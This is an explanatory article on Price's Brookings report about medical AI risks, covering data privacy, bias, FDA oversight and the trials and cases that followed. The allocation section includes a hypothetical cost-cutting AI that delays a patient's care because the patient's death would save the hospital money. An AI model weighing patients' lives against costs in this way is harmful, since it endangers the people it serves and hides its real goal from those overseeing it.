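# W. Nicholson Price II's Brookings report on the risks and remedies of AI in health care

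## What the report argues and where it came from

On 14 November 2019 the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington, published *Risks and remedies for artificial intelligence in health care*, a report of about 1,500 words and eleven footnotes by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Price sets out four uses of AI in medicine, six risks and three groups of remedies. His subject is medical AI, meaning software that learns patterns from health data and uses them to predict, diagnose, recommend, document or allocate. People in the field sometimes disagree about which technologies count as AI, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2024).

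The report belongs to Brookings' *AI Governance* series, in which scholars from inside and outside the institution identify problems that AI raises and propose policies to address them. Its natural readers are policymakers, and Price assumes no knowledge of computing or health law. Brookings discloses that Microsoft supports the AI initiative behind the series and that Google gives the institution general, unrestricted funding, but says that donations do not influence the findings. The Google funding is relevant because Price's first example of useful medical AI is a Google program, though the example is a fair one, since the research had appeared in *Nature* that year.

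Price had by then spent several years studying the law of what he calls black-box medicine, care that relies on algorithms whose reasoning doctors cannot follow. He published an article under that title in 2015 and another on how to regulate it in 2017, and he has since written about biased data, liability and the doctor's role as a check on software. The Brookings report gives many of these ideas only a sentence or two, so the longer articles often explain them better.

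### Four uses, and how to tell whether each one works

The use that gets the most attention is doing what no doctor can do. Price's example is the Google program, which predicts acute kidney injury up to two days before it happens. A more modest use is to let non-specialists do some of a specialist's work. Several programs make diagnoses from images of the eye that would otherwise require an ophthalmologist, so a general practitioner, a technician or even a patient can use them. Specialists are scarce in many places. In a longer article from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence in the Medical System* (2019), Price mentions that Liberia had six ophthalmologists in 2016 for a population of 4.5 million.

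AI could also relieve doctors of some drudgery. They spend much of the day searching and filling in the electronic health record (EHR), a clinic or hospital's digital file of a patient's history, tests and notes. Software could find the relevant parts of the record and turn a recorded conversation into notes. The last use Price describes, managing patients and resources, is the one the public sees least. An AI system might predict which departments will need extra staff next week, or suggest which of two patients would gain more from a scarce treatment. It might also, "more controversially", identify the practices that bring in the most revenue.

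In the Brookings report, Price discusses the quality of all these systems under a single heading and mostly asks who should check it. He leaves out a prior question that he raises in the longer article, which is what it would mean for a system to be good, and the answer depends on how the system is used.

Reading eye images is the easy case because a specialist can check the software's answer against the same picture. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, allowed one such system, IDx-DR, onto the market in 2018. An operator with minimal training photographs the retina. One algorithm checks the image quality, and another determines whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) and needs further care. Software from a wealthy teaching hospital may not work as well in a poorer clinic, a problem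 that Price calls contextual bias. He thinks the FDA could handle it by asking developers for evidence from several settings.

When a program outperforms every doctor, nobody can check its answers. Clinical trials help, but Price points out that they are not always feasible, especially for software that keeps learning after its release. The alternative is to track patients' outcomes, which is not how the FDA has traditionally validated products. Those outcomes can also be hard to interpret. If doctors act on a correct warning of kidney injury and prevent the injury, the record will look just like a false alarm.

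Bad note-taking software does harm indirectly. It puts errors into patients' records, and someone later uses thousands of those records to test another AI system, which is then judged against faulty data. Price also questions the software's benefit, in a footnote to the article that he left out of the Brookings report. Time saved on paperwork helps patients only if doctors choose to spend it with them, and doctors may see more patients instead.

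Allocation is the hardest problem because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still be indefensible. A hospital bed could go to whoever arrived first, the sickest patient, the one who would benefit most or the one who can pay most. Doctors, administrators and insurers may disagree about which is right, and the developer may not make it easy to find out which rule the system follows. Price imagines an AI system, built to hold down costs, that recommends delaying a doctor's visit to a patient. The reason might be that other patients need the doctor more urgently, or that the system predicts this patient will die quickly without the visit, which would save the hospital money. Testing the system's predictive accuracy would not show which reason applies, so someone has to find out what the system is optimizing for and who chose that goal.

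### Six risks and three remedies

Price lists the risks and remedies separately and connects only some of them. The table shows each risk beside any remedy he offers for it.

| Risk | What Price fears | What he offers |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries and error | One faulty system could injure thousands of patients | Quality oversight by the FDA, hospitals, professional bodies or insurers |
| Data availability | Records lie scattered across providers and insurers | Government standards, technical support and investment in datasets |
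| Privacy | Developers collect data widely, and AI infers what patients never disclosed | Safeguards for large public datasets; nothing on inference |
| Bias and inequality | AI learns from unrepresentative data, or from unequal care | No remedy of its own; better data would help with the first part |
| Professional realignment | Doctors may lose the ability to catch AI errors | Medical education |
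| Nirvana fallacy | Policymakers reject AI because it is imperfect | No remedy |

The most serious gap between the report's risks and its remedies concerns bias. Price says that AI can go wrong even when it learns from accurate and representative records, if those records document unequal treatment. Collecting more such records does not fix that. He also worries about software that can deduce an illness from somebody's behaviour, but the only privacy remedy he mentions is protecting datasets.

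The report does not discuss who pays when a patient is injured. This is odd, because Price knew the subject well. In 2019 he published an article in *JAMA* with Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen on the potential liability of physicians who use AI. The Brookings report cites an article on injury law in one footnote, but only to support a point about doctors losing their skills.

### The nirvana fallacy

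The last item on Price's list is a mistake people make about AI, while the others are things that might go wrong with AI itself. The idea goes back to the economist Harold Demsetz, who in *Information and Efficiency* (1969) attacked a habit he saw in his own profession of describing an ideal arrangement, finding that the real one falls short, and concluding that the real one is inefficient. His particular target, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, was Kenneth Arrow. Demsetz objected that the ideal isn't available, and he wanted economists to compare real arrangements with each other, flaws included.

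A tax on pollution may work perfectly in a textbook, but, as the economics blog behind Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) explains, self-interested legislators have to pass a real policy and self-interested regulators have to run it. (Demsetz wrote of a nirvana "approach" or "viewpoint". He kept the word "fallacy" for three errors that he thought it encouraged: believing that the grass is greener elsewhere, expecting a free lunch, and supposing that people could be different.)

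In medicine, the mistake is to compare an AI tool with perfect care instead of the care patients already get. If a critic declares a scan-reading tool unsafe because it misses some tumours, and a hospital turns it down, the hospital's patients still rely on doctors who also miss tumours, but nobody has counted how many. This is what Price means by the "risk of perpetuating a problematic status quo".

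Price reverses Demsetz's argument. Demsetz criticized people who want to replace an existing arrangement because it falls short of an ideal, while Price criticizes people who keep the existing arrangement because its replacement falls short of one. The argument applies equally in both cases, so it doesn't favor AI. A hospital that takes Demsetz seriously has to judge an AI tool as it will actually run, with hurried staff and patchy data.

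Chen, Beam and colleagues (2022) describe almost the same error, which they call the "Superhuman Human Fallacy", in *Potential Trade-Offs and Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence*, a National Academy of Medicine chapter first published a month after Price's report. The fallacy is to dismiss a system because it is imperfect or fails to beat the best human. But they also think it reasonable to ask more of a machine than of a person because automation can have such far-reaching effects, even though nobody knows how much more to ask and waiting for perfection can itself lead to deaths. Price's own observation that one flawed system can hurt far more people than one bad doctor supports holding machines to this higher standard.

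A comparison with the status quo can also mislead when it relies on averages. Suppose that current care fails 10% of patients in a town of 900 majority and 100 minority patients, which makes 100 failures. An AI system that fails 6% of the majority and 20% of the minority would reduce the total to 74 but double the failures among minority patients from 10 to 20. Chen and colleagues warn of this pattern where a system has had too little data on some patients to learn from. They also recount a case in which a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there saved them. Using the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered these patients, even if it predicted deaths well in general.

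Another weakness of Price's version is that it contrasts using AI with doing nothing, when a hospital can often test the tool first and adopt it later. Suppose a tool will prevent ten injuries a month if it is good and cause ten a month if it is bad, and that a conclusive test takes six months. Testing first would mean 60 preventable injuries if the tool is good, but would avoid 360 if the tool is bad and would otherwise have run for three years before anybody noticed. On these invented numbers, testing first is better whenever the chance that the tool is bad exceeds one in seven. If the test took longer, or the hospital watched its tools closely enough to catch a bad one within weeks, adopting the tool immediately could easily be better. So the accusation of a nirvana fallacy is of little use until somebody has estimated how good the tool is likely to be and how quickly its failures would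 be noticed.

### A trial against usual care

Swedish researchers have since made the kind of comparison Demsetz asked for. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women in the MASAI trial to one of two ways of reading a screening mammogram. In the control group, two radiologists read each image, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored the image for cancer risk. One radiologist read images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

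The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per thousand women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without (93 cases). The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI narrowly met the team's standard, which was to rule out a rate more than 20% higher than usual care. But the interval also includes no difference, so the 12% fall in AusDoc's headline is a best guess that chance could easily explain.

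The evidence on detection is firmer. Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers at screening, or 80.5% of all the cancers that came to light in their group, while those without it found 262, or 73.8%. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) recounts, found that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the extra ones may have been slow cancers that would have surfaced much later or never, and it will take further screening rounds to find out.

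This is still a strong case for a health service that is short of radiologists, because the results are at least close to those of usual care and take much less work. The evidence comes from one AI system on one type of machine, in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The gain in detection held across age groups and breast densities, but the team did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can tell from the trial whether results were worse for some racial or ethnic groups. Kristina Lång, who led the research, wants health services to use tested tools and keep monitoring them.

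### Reception

The report met with approval and very little argument in 2019. Healthcare IT News published a summary, Jeff Rowe's *AI Report*, on the day the report came out. Rowe repeats most of Price's points without criticism but omits the allocation of resources and the nirvana fallacy, arguably the two most likely to provoke disagreement. An Australian health computing blog reprinted the opening pages under the title *Here Is Really Sensible Article on AI* (2019), and one reader wondered in reply whether lobbyists would steer the policymakers. Giving Compass, a site for charitable donors, published an extract.

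After that, the report's influence is hard to trace, including any effect on later policy. *Artificial Intelligence In Health And Health Care*, which Price co-wrote with Matheny, Goldsack and nine others, sets out priorities for a National Academy of Medicine initiative for 2025. In March 2025, Brookings returned to the subject with *Health and AI*, which again named algorithmic bias and data privacy among the risks.

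## Data, privacy and bias

Medical AI learns mostly from records that doctors and insurers keep for other reasons, and in the United States those records are scattered. For example, a woman with diabetes might change jobs and get a new insurer that does not cover visits to her old clinic, so she would have to find a new doctor. The old clinic would keep ten years of her blood tests, while the new one would start with an almost empty file. Each insurer would have the bills for the years it covered her, and the pharmacy would have a list of her drugs. Price does not explain how, but he expects this scattering to cause errors, leave datasets incomplete and make data expensive to gather, which limits who can build medical AI.

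The errors arise because a gap in a record can be mistaken for a good outcome. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be back in hospital within a month of going home. If it discharges a man on Monday and an ambulance takes him to a different hospital on Friday, the first hospital's records show no return. Software that learns from those records will treat similar patients as safe to discharge. Another million records from the same hospital would not correct this, since they would also leave out care given elsewhere. People who often change or lose their insurance will tend to have the most gaps in their records, so the errors probably affect them most.

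To fill the gaps, a developer has to negotiate with every clinic, insurer and pharmacy, convert their formats and work out which files belong to the same person without a national patient number. A start-up pays about as much for this as Google does, but Google can spread the cost over many more products. It is cheaper to make a deal with one large hospital that already keeps good records. Price (2019) observes in *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* that the hospitals with the best data tend to be academic medical centers and other leading institutions, so developers who choose the cheaper option are likely to train their software on those hospitals' patients.

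### The University of Chicago lawsuit

Google made a deal of this kind with the University of Chicago, and in 2017 they began research on software to reduce readmissions and predict other medical events. The university gave Google the records of every adult treated in its hospital from January 2010 to June 2016, according to Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer's opinion in *Dinerstein v. Google*. It removed names and other direct identifiers but left in the dates of treatment and, according to the law firm Metaverse Law, doctors' free-text notes. In return, the university received a perpetual licence to use the resulting models. The contract forbade Google to identify anyone.

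Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in June 2015, sued both organizations on behalf of the patients. He argued that the records were not anonymous to Google, because it has location data for many people's phones and could in theory match a phone that spent three days at the hospital to a record with the same dates. HIPAA, the 1996 federal health privacy law, does not let patients sue, so he brought claims under state law, based partly on the promise of confidentiality in the hospital's paperwork.

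Pallmeyer dismissed Dinerstein's case in 2020 because the complaint did not state a valid claim. In July 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on different grounds. It found that Dinerstein lacked standing, the concrete injury a plaintiff needs to sue in federal court. According to Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), a broken promise is not enough for standing unless it causes harm, even if someone else profited. The judges found the risk that Google would identify him too speculative. The same court had earlier let customers of the retailer Neiman Marcus sue over exposed card details because their risk of fraud was substantial.

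A patient in Dinerstein's position therefore has little recourse in federal court until someone misuses the data. The appeals court did not decide whether the hospital had handed over too much. In practice, the Chicago patients' protection came from a contract between the two organizations that wanted to share their records.

### What software can guess

Price's other privacy worry is that software can infer a person's illness without hospital records or a data leak. His example is Parkinson's disease, which can make the hands shake. A computer tracks the pointer as its owner moves the mouse, and a tremor adds small wobbles to the path. Software that has compared the paths of people with and without the disease can look for the same wobbles in someone else's. That person may not know that anything is wrong, and a bank or life insurer might want that information. Price's source, in the Harvard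 article, is a 2018 study by Ryen White and colleagues that also drew on people's web searches.

A wrong guess could hurt people too. Suppose 1% of people have the disease, and the software flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 80 who are ill and 495 who are not, so about six in seven flags would be false.

HIPAA does little about this because it applies to particular organizations, mainly hospitals, doctors, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. If a neurology clinic ran the mouse software on its patients, HIPAA would protect the results as part of their medical records, but it would not normally protect the same guess made by a web browser's maker about its users.

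Asking permission does not solve the problem either. Evans (2023), in *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*, points out that once enough similar people have agreed to take part in a study, software can draw conclusions about a person who refused. She also expects removing names to protect people less as algorithms get better at identifying them. Evans is more sympathetic to an older tradition in medical privacy, which puts duties on whoever holds the data. That approach seems better for inference, since a duty could stop the browser company from selling a guess about anybody's health, whatever its users had agreed to. Washington State moved towards this approach in 2023 with the My Health My Data Act, which covers health information that companies infer from other data.

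Some patients have begun to move their own records outside HIPAA's protection. KFF, a health policy research organization, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 13% had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to an AI tool. Of those who had, 65% were concerned about the privacy of that information, compared with 77% of all adults.

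In July 2026 OpenAI began letting US users connect their hospital records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) presents this as a way to bring scattered records together, and it might be very useful for the diabetic woman with two clinics. The company promises not to train its foundation models on connected records, or on conversations that use them, and not to use them to target advertisements. If she disconnects a clinic, OpenAI will delete the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in her conversations stays until she deletes those conversations.

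The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has republished *OpenAI Launched ChatGPT Health and Quietly Moved Your Medical Records Outside HIPAA*, which warns that OpenAI's terms of service now govern the data and that the company can change those terms whenever it likes. This is a real weakness, though the warning understates the protection the law gives. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that break their own privacy promises, as it did with the drug-discount firm GoodRx in 2023, but it has much less power over companies that promise little. Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen (2026), in *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot*, also warn of discrimination and wider health disparities.

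### Data as a public service

Price's most ambitious remedy for scattered data is for governments to pay for large datasets. He cites All of Us in the United States and UK Biobank in Britain. With datasets like these, small developers don't have to negotiate with hospitals, and the organizers can seek out patients whom a single hospital would miss.

All of Us belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. In June 2026 it released data on more than 747,000 people, including 535,000 whole genome sequences. NIH (2026) says this makes it the world's largest database combining genomes and health records. But the database has only about 482,000 health records, so roughly a third of participants appear to have none. This suggests that even the federal government has trouble collecting scattered files. The amount of record data still grew by 22% in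 this release, partly because participants sent in their own records.

Researchers can register with the All of Us Research Program for free, but their institution must first sign an agreement with it. According to the program, a "Registered Tier" then gives them health records, surveys and readings from wearable devices, and a "Controlled Tier" adds genomes and more detailed records. They work on the program's online platform. The program's *Researcher Workbench* gives each user $300 of computing and storage and charges for the rest. This is cheap compared with a deal with a hospital, but training a large model would use up the $300 very quickly.

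The program's main difficulty is a lack of funding. Its budget was $541 million in the 2023 fiscal year and had fallen by 72% by 2026, according to the advocacy group Friends of All of Us (2026), as a ten-year fund that Congress created in 2016 ran down. NIH's *Funding and Research Partnerships* projects $122 million for 2027, while Friends of All of Us gives $113.8 million. Other parts of NIH and two other federal agencies contributed about $106 million in 2026, mostly for specific scientific priorities. All of Us has responded by enrolling fewer people, collecting less data and delaying its work on recruiting children. If this continues, the data will still describe the patients and treatments of the early 2020s long after medical practice has changed.

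UK Biobank is older and has a fixed membership of 500,000 people, who joined between 2006 and 2010 at ages 40 to 69. The charity Wellcome and Britain's Medical Research Council have long been among its main funders. Scientists anywhere can apply to use the data. UK Biobank reviews each application, makes the institution sign a contract to keep the data secure, and requires researchers to work on its online platform.

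In April 2026 UK Biobank's staff found its data for sale on a Chinese shopping site that Alibaba owns. Researchers at three institutions with permission to use the data had leaked it. The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reports that the listings covered all 500,000 volunteers and that an investigation in March had already found dozens of leaks through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The chief executive, Rory Collins, apologized to the participants. He says in *A message to our participants* that Alibaba removed the listings, apparently before anybody bought the data, and that the listings contained no names, addresses or NHS numbers. But UK Biobank has warned that outsiders could identify participants who post their family history online, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach*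 (2026).

These are the same two safeguards the University of Chicago relied on, a contract and the removal of names. The contract failed, so only the removal of names still protected the data. Keeping data inside a platform protects it better than either safeguard, but UK Biobank had not strictly limited the size of the files researchers could take out. It has now done so, and it plans to check exports automatically by around the end of 2026.

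AI models could also leak data, because a generative model may memorize parts of its training data and reproduce them later. NIH has therefore stopped researchers from sharing generative models trained on human genomic data from its controlled-access repositories, a ban that NIH's *NOT-OD-25-118* describes as a temporary pause. The ban protects the people whose data is in the repositories, but it also prevents other scientists from examining the models or building on them.

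### Patients who are missing from the data

Even a secure and well-funded dataset would reduce some kinds of bias much more than others. It should help most when software was trained on too few patients of a certain kind, as happened with the Google kidney program that Price praises. Tomašev and colleagues (2019), in *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury*, trained the program on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, only about 6% of whom were women. It predicted 55.8% of the episodes of kidney injury in hospital up to 48 hours ahead, with two false alarms for every correct one.

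Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*, rebuilt the main parts of the model and tested it on veterans and on patients at a large academic hospital. It did worse for women in both places, which an overall score would have hidden. The team then updated the model with records from the academic hospital, which had similar numbers of men and women. This closed most of the gap there, but the gap among veterans remained. Better data can therefore fix much of the problem, but the number of women does not fully explain it. The original records included about 45,000 women, and something about women veterans or their care probably matters too.

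Paying for recruitment is not enough to find the missing patients. In the Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation's *Expert Q&A*, Price describes a cycle that he studied with Ana Bracic and Shawneequa Callier. Researchers recruit too few people from a minority group, the group becomes less engaged, and researchers conclude that its members are not interested in research and make even less effort to recruit them. Evans worries that strict consent rules make the problem worse because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. In UK Biobank, for example, only about 5.5% of the people invited took part, and Fry and colleagues found in 2017 that participants were healthier and lived in less deprived areas than the general population.

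All of Us has tried much harder to reach everybody, and NIH says that 86% of its participants come from groups that medical research has historically neglected. But NIH counts women, older adults and rural residents among those groups, so the figure is weak evidence that the data include enough people from any one group.

Contextual bias is harder to fix because it can arise even when the data are accurate and the care they record was excellent. Price gives the example of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York. Its doctors may sensibly prescribe a powerful mixture of chemotherapy drugs with potentially fatal side effects, because specialist nurses can step in if something goes wrong. Software trained only on this hospital's data will associate the mixture with good outcomes. Since the data don't include patients treated without those nurses, the software may recommend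 the same drugs to a community hospital where a milder treatment would be safer.

Price admitted in 2019 that he could not yet point to a case of this happening. Whether it happens also depends on the task. He cites a study by Bellemo and colleagues that validated an eye-screening model in Zambia after it was trained on data from patients in Singapore. Reading a photograph depends much less on local nurses than chemotherapy does.

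He doubts that doctors will catch these mistakes, since the clinics that most need AI often lack a well-trained doctor. Warning labels would not help much either. Clinics might ignore them, and a rural clinic that followed a label against using a famous hospital's software would lose its benefits. Price would rather have public investment in data from poorer clinics, and he also wants the FDA to ask for evidence from several settings. Both are necessary, because data from a rural clinic allow software to learn what happens there, but testing is needed to show whether it has.

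### Unequal care and the wrong goal

Price uses the treatment of pain as an example of how accurate records can document unequal care. He cites *Racial disparities in pain management of children with appendicitis in emergency departments* (Goyal and colleagues, 2015), which used a national survey of US hospital visits from 2003 to 2010. About 43% of white children with appendicitis received an opioid, compared with 21% of Black children. Among children in severe pain, a Black child's odds of getting an opioid were about a fifth of a white child's after adjustment for other differences.

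The survey included few Black children, so the last figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from 0.06 to 0.9. Ten times as many records would have allowed a more exact estimate of the gap, but an AI system trained on them would also have reproduced the gap more exactly. Price does not expect further training to correct the bias, because an unbiased doctor who follows biased advice will make biased decisions, which become the next round of training data.

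Different data might help. If nurses recorded each child's pain level an hour after treatment, a developer could train software to recommend what relieves pain instead of what doctors usually prescribe. Even this would work only if the nurses took every child's pain equally seriously.

Software can also be unfair because its makers gave it the wrong goal. Three weeks before the Brookings report came out, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) published the best-known case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It scored patients by their predicted cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. At the score that automatically qualified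 patients for the extra help, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those who got help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so more billing data would only have made it better at predicting the wrong thing. Obermeyer's team and the developer reduced the bias by 84% with a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. They could do this because the records included diagnoses and test results as well as bills, so they could see how sick the patients were. All of Us could support the same kind of check on other systems if their developers were willing to disclose what each one is designed to predict.

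## Patient injuries and who checks the systems

The first risk Price lists is that AI will sometimes make mistakes that hurt patients. A system might recommend the wrong drug, miss a tumor or give a hospital bed to the patient who needs it less. Doctors make all these mistakes too, but Price gives two reasons why software's mistakes might be different.

Price suggests that patients and doctors may react differently to injuries caused by software than to those caused by human error, though he doesn't say how. *Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 psychology paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. A hospital might therefore abandon a useful tool after one publicized death. Software errors could also draw less reaction than human ones, since a patient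 who never learns that software was involved cannot complain about it.

The other reason is that a fault in a widely used system can harm far more patients than one doctor's errors. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 doctors each see 1,000 patients a year and harm one of them. If one doctor's rate of harm doubles, that doctor harms one more patient a year, but if all the doctors rely on the same system and a fault in it doubles everyone's rate, they harm 1,000 more.

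A developer can also repair a shared fault everywhere at once, which is faster than retraining 1,000 doctors. If the developer fixes the fault after a month, about 83 extra patients are injured, instead of 1,000 over a full year. But someone has to notice the fault first. Each doctor in the example sees only one extra injury a year, which looks like bad luck, so the pattern appears only when someone combines the records of many doctors.

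### Recalls and injuries

Recalls give a rough idea of how often AI medical devices have problems. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 43 of 903 FDA-authorized devices (4.8%) had been recalled, half of them within about 1.2 years of authorization. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical study, whereas about half of all authorized AI devices have a public one, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. This is consistent with poorly tested devices failing more often, but 43 is a small number and the two groups may differ in other ways.

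Many devices reach the market with little testing because the law allows it. Nearly all AI devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, this route does not require a prospective test on people.

A recall doesn't necessarily mean anyone was hurt, and often the maker only has to correct the software. Injuries are much harder to count than recalls. The FDA collects injury reports in a database called MAUDE, but someone must first realize that software contributed to the injury. If a radiologist and an AI system both miss a tumor, the patient's file may show only a missed tumor. Recall figures also leave out systems that the FDA never reviewed.

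The best-known example of a widely shared fault is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, provided it to hundreds of hospitals. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that the model scored 0.63 when outsiders tested it, far below the advertised performance. Given one patient who will develop sepsis and one who won't, a model with this score gives the higher risk to the right patient 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Wong and colleagues, who published the test in 2021, found that the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Doctors may have caught many of those cases themselves, so the missed cases did not necessarily lead to injuries. But hospitals had been using the model for years before anyone published a large independent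 test.

### What the FDA reviews

Whether the FDA checks a system depends first on the system's intended purpose. The FDA's definition of a medical device, from section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers products meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. This includes a program that looks for cancer in a scan but not one that predicts next week's staffing needs.

Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It excluded administrative software, electronic patient records, programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle, and programs that merely store or display test results. It also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians recommendations. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, which the law firm Covington sets out:

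1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that compares a patient's prescriptions with a published guideline, and shows the doctor the guideline, can meet all four requirements, but one that reads mammograms cannot. Requiring that doctors be able to review a program's reasoning effectively makes them the safety check instead of the FDA. This makes sense for the prescription program but much less for the black-box systems Price studies.

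A system that counts as a medical device can also escape FDA review because of who made it. The FDA reviews products before companies sell them, but a hospital that builds a system for its own patients isn't selling anything. The agency has also traditionally avoided regulating the practice of medicine. Price says only that the FDA "typically" does not oversee these systems, so the exemption is partly a matter of habit. He uses the term "oversight gap" for all the systems that escape review, whether because of what the software does or who made it.

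The gap is now very large. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025 and that 51% of those, or about four in ten of all hospitals, used tools they had developed themselves. Most of these had probably adapted a commercial model, for example by writing their own instructions for it, rather than building one from scratch. More than half of hospitals also used AI for billing or scheduling, and the FDA does not review software for those tasks, whoever makes it.

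### How the line moved in 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support software and widened the gap further. Under the 2022 version, software counted as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Developers therefore had a reason to add options that no sensible doctor would choose. The device rules still cover such software, but the FDA now chooses not to enforce them (a policy called enforcement discretion) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate.

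The FDA will also leave some risk scores alone. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) describe the FDA's example, a program that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The program needs review if it also uses genetic data whose relevance nobody has established, or if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. Developers have to guess whether it needs review if it predicts trouble a week ahead.

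Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Some of the old rules were hard to defend, especially the one about lists. Gonzalez and Newberger also think the FDA has been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry that risk scores could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. The FDA has not changed its reading of the law, so it can withdraw its discretion later, but by then many hospitals may depend on the products.

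A second guidance document, issued the same day, covers wearable devices. A wristband that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if its maker offers it only for wellness and meets several other conditions, including not claiming to diagnose disease. The FDA had earlier warned the company WHOOP that estimating blood pressure was inherently medical.

Neither document specifically mentions AI. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI with 26 questions. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the agency is considering rating each function by how independently it acts and by what would happen if it were wrong. Software that only informs a doctor would rank lowest on independence, and software that acts without supervision highest. The stakes would be rated separately, and MedTech Dive reports that the FDA contrasts a system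 that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat by itself with one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA also asks how to test such systems before sale. A developer might first run a system through standard sets of medical problems and then confirm the results in a clinic, for example through shadow deployment, in which the software processes real cases but does not influence the patients' care. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful tools to patients sooner, but it is safe only if someone does the monitoring. Lenz says the FDA has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

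The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has no legal force and does not address whether the agency already has the powers it would need. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper also leaves open which generative AI functions are devices, the question many developers most want answered. Formal policy could be months or years away.

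### What hospitals, doctors and industry want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and commenters disagree about who should check the systems. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of their products because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, says it also wants oversight that depends on risk.

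The American Hospital Association (AHA) had already made a similar case in December 2025, in reply to an earlier FDA request about measuring how AI devices perform in use. It asked for standards that would apply to vendors and developers after hospitals start using a device. It also asked the FDA to deal with the lack of resources at rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients, according to 24x7 Magazine.

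Industry is more worried about where the FDA sets its boundaries. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports rating risk by independence and consequences but opposes using the ratings as new legal classes. It argues that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the boundary instead of the actual risk. This concern is reasonable because, in the FDA's 24-hour example, a developer could avoid review by predicting heart trouble over a longer period, even if doctors used the score the same way. The Chamber also asks the FDA not to assume that software is riskier just because patients use it.

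Makers' testing cannot replace local evaluation, which means testing a system on the data of the hospital that will use it. The providers are right that the maker knows most about how a model works, but the maker needs a hospital's help to see how the model performs on that hospital's patients, and contextual bias will show up only there.

### Can hospitals do the checking?

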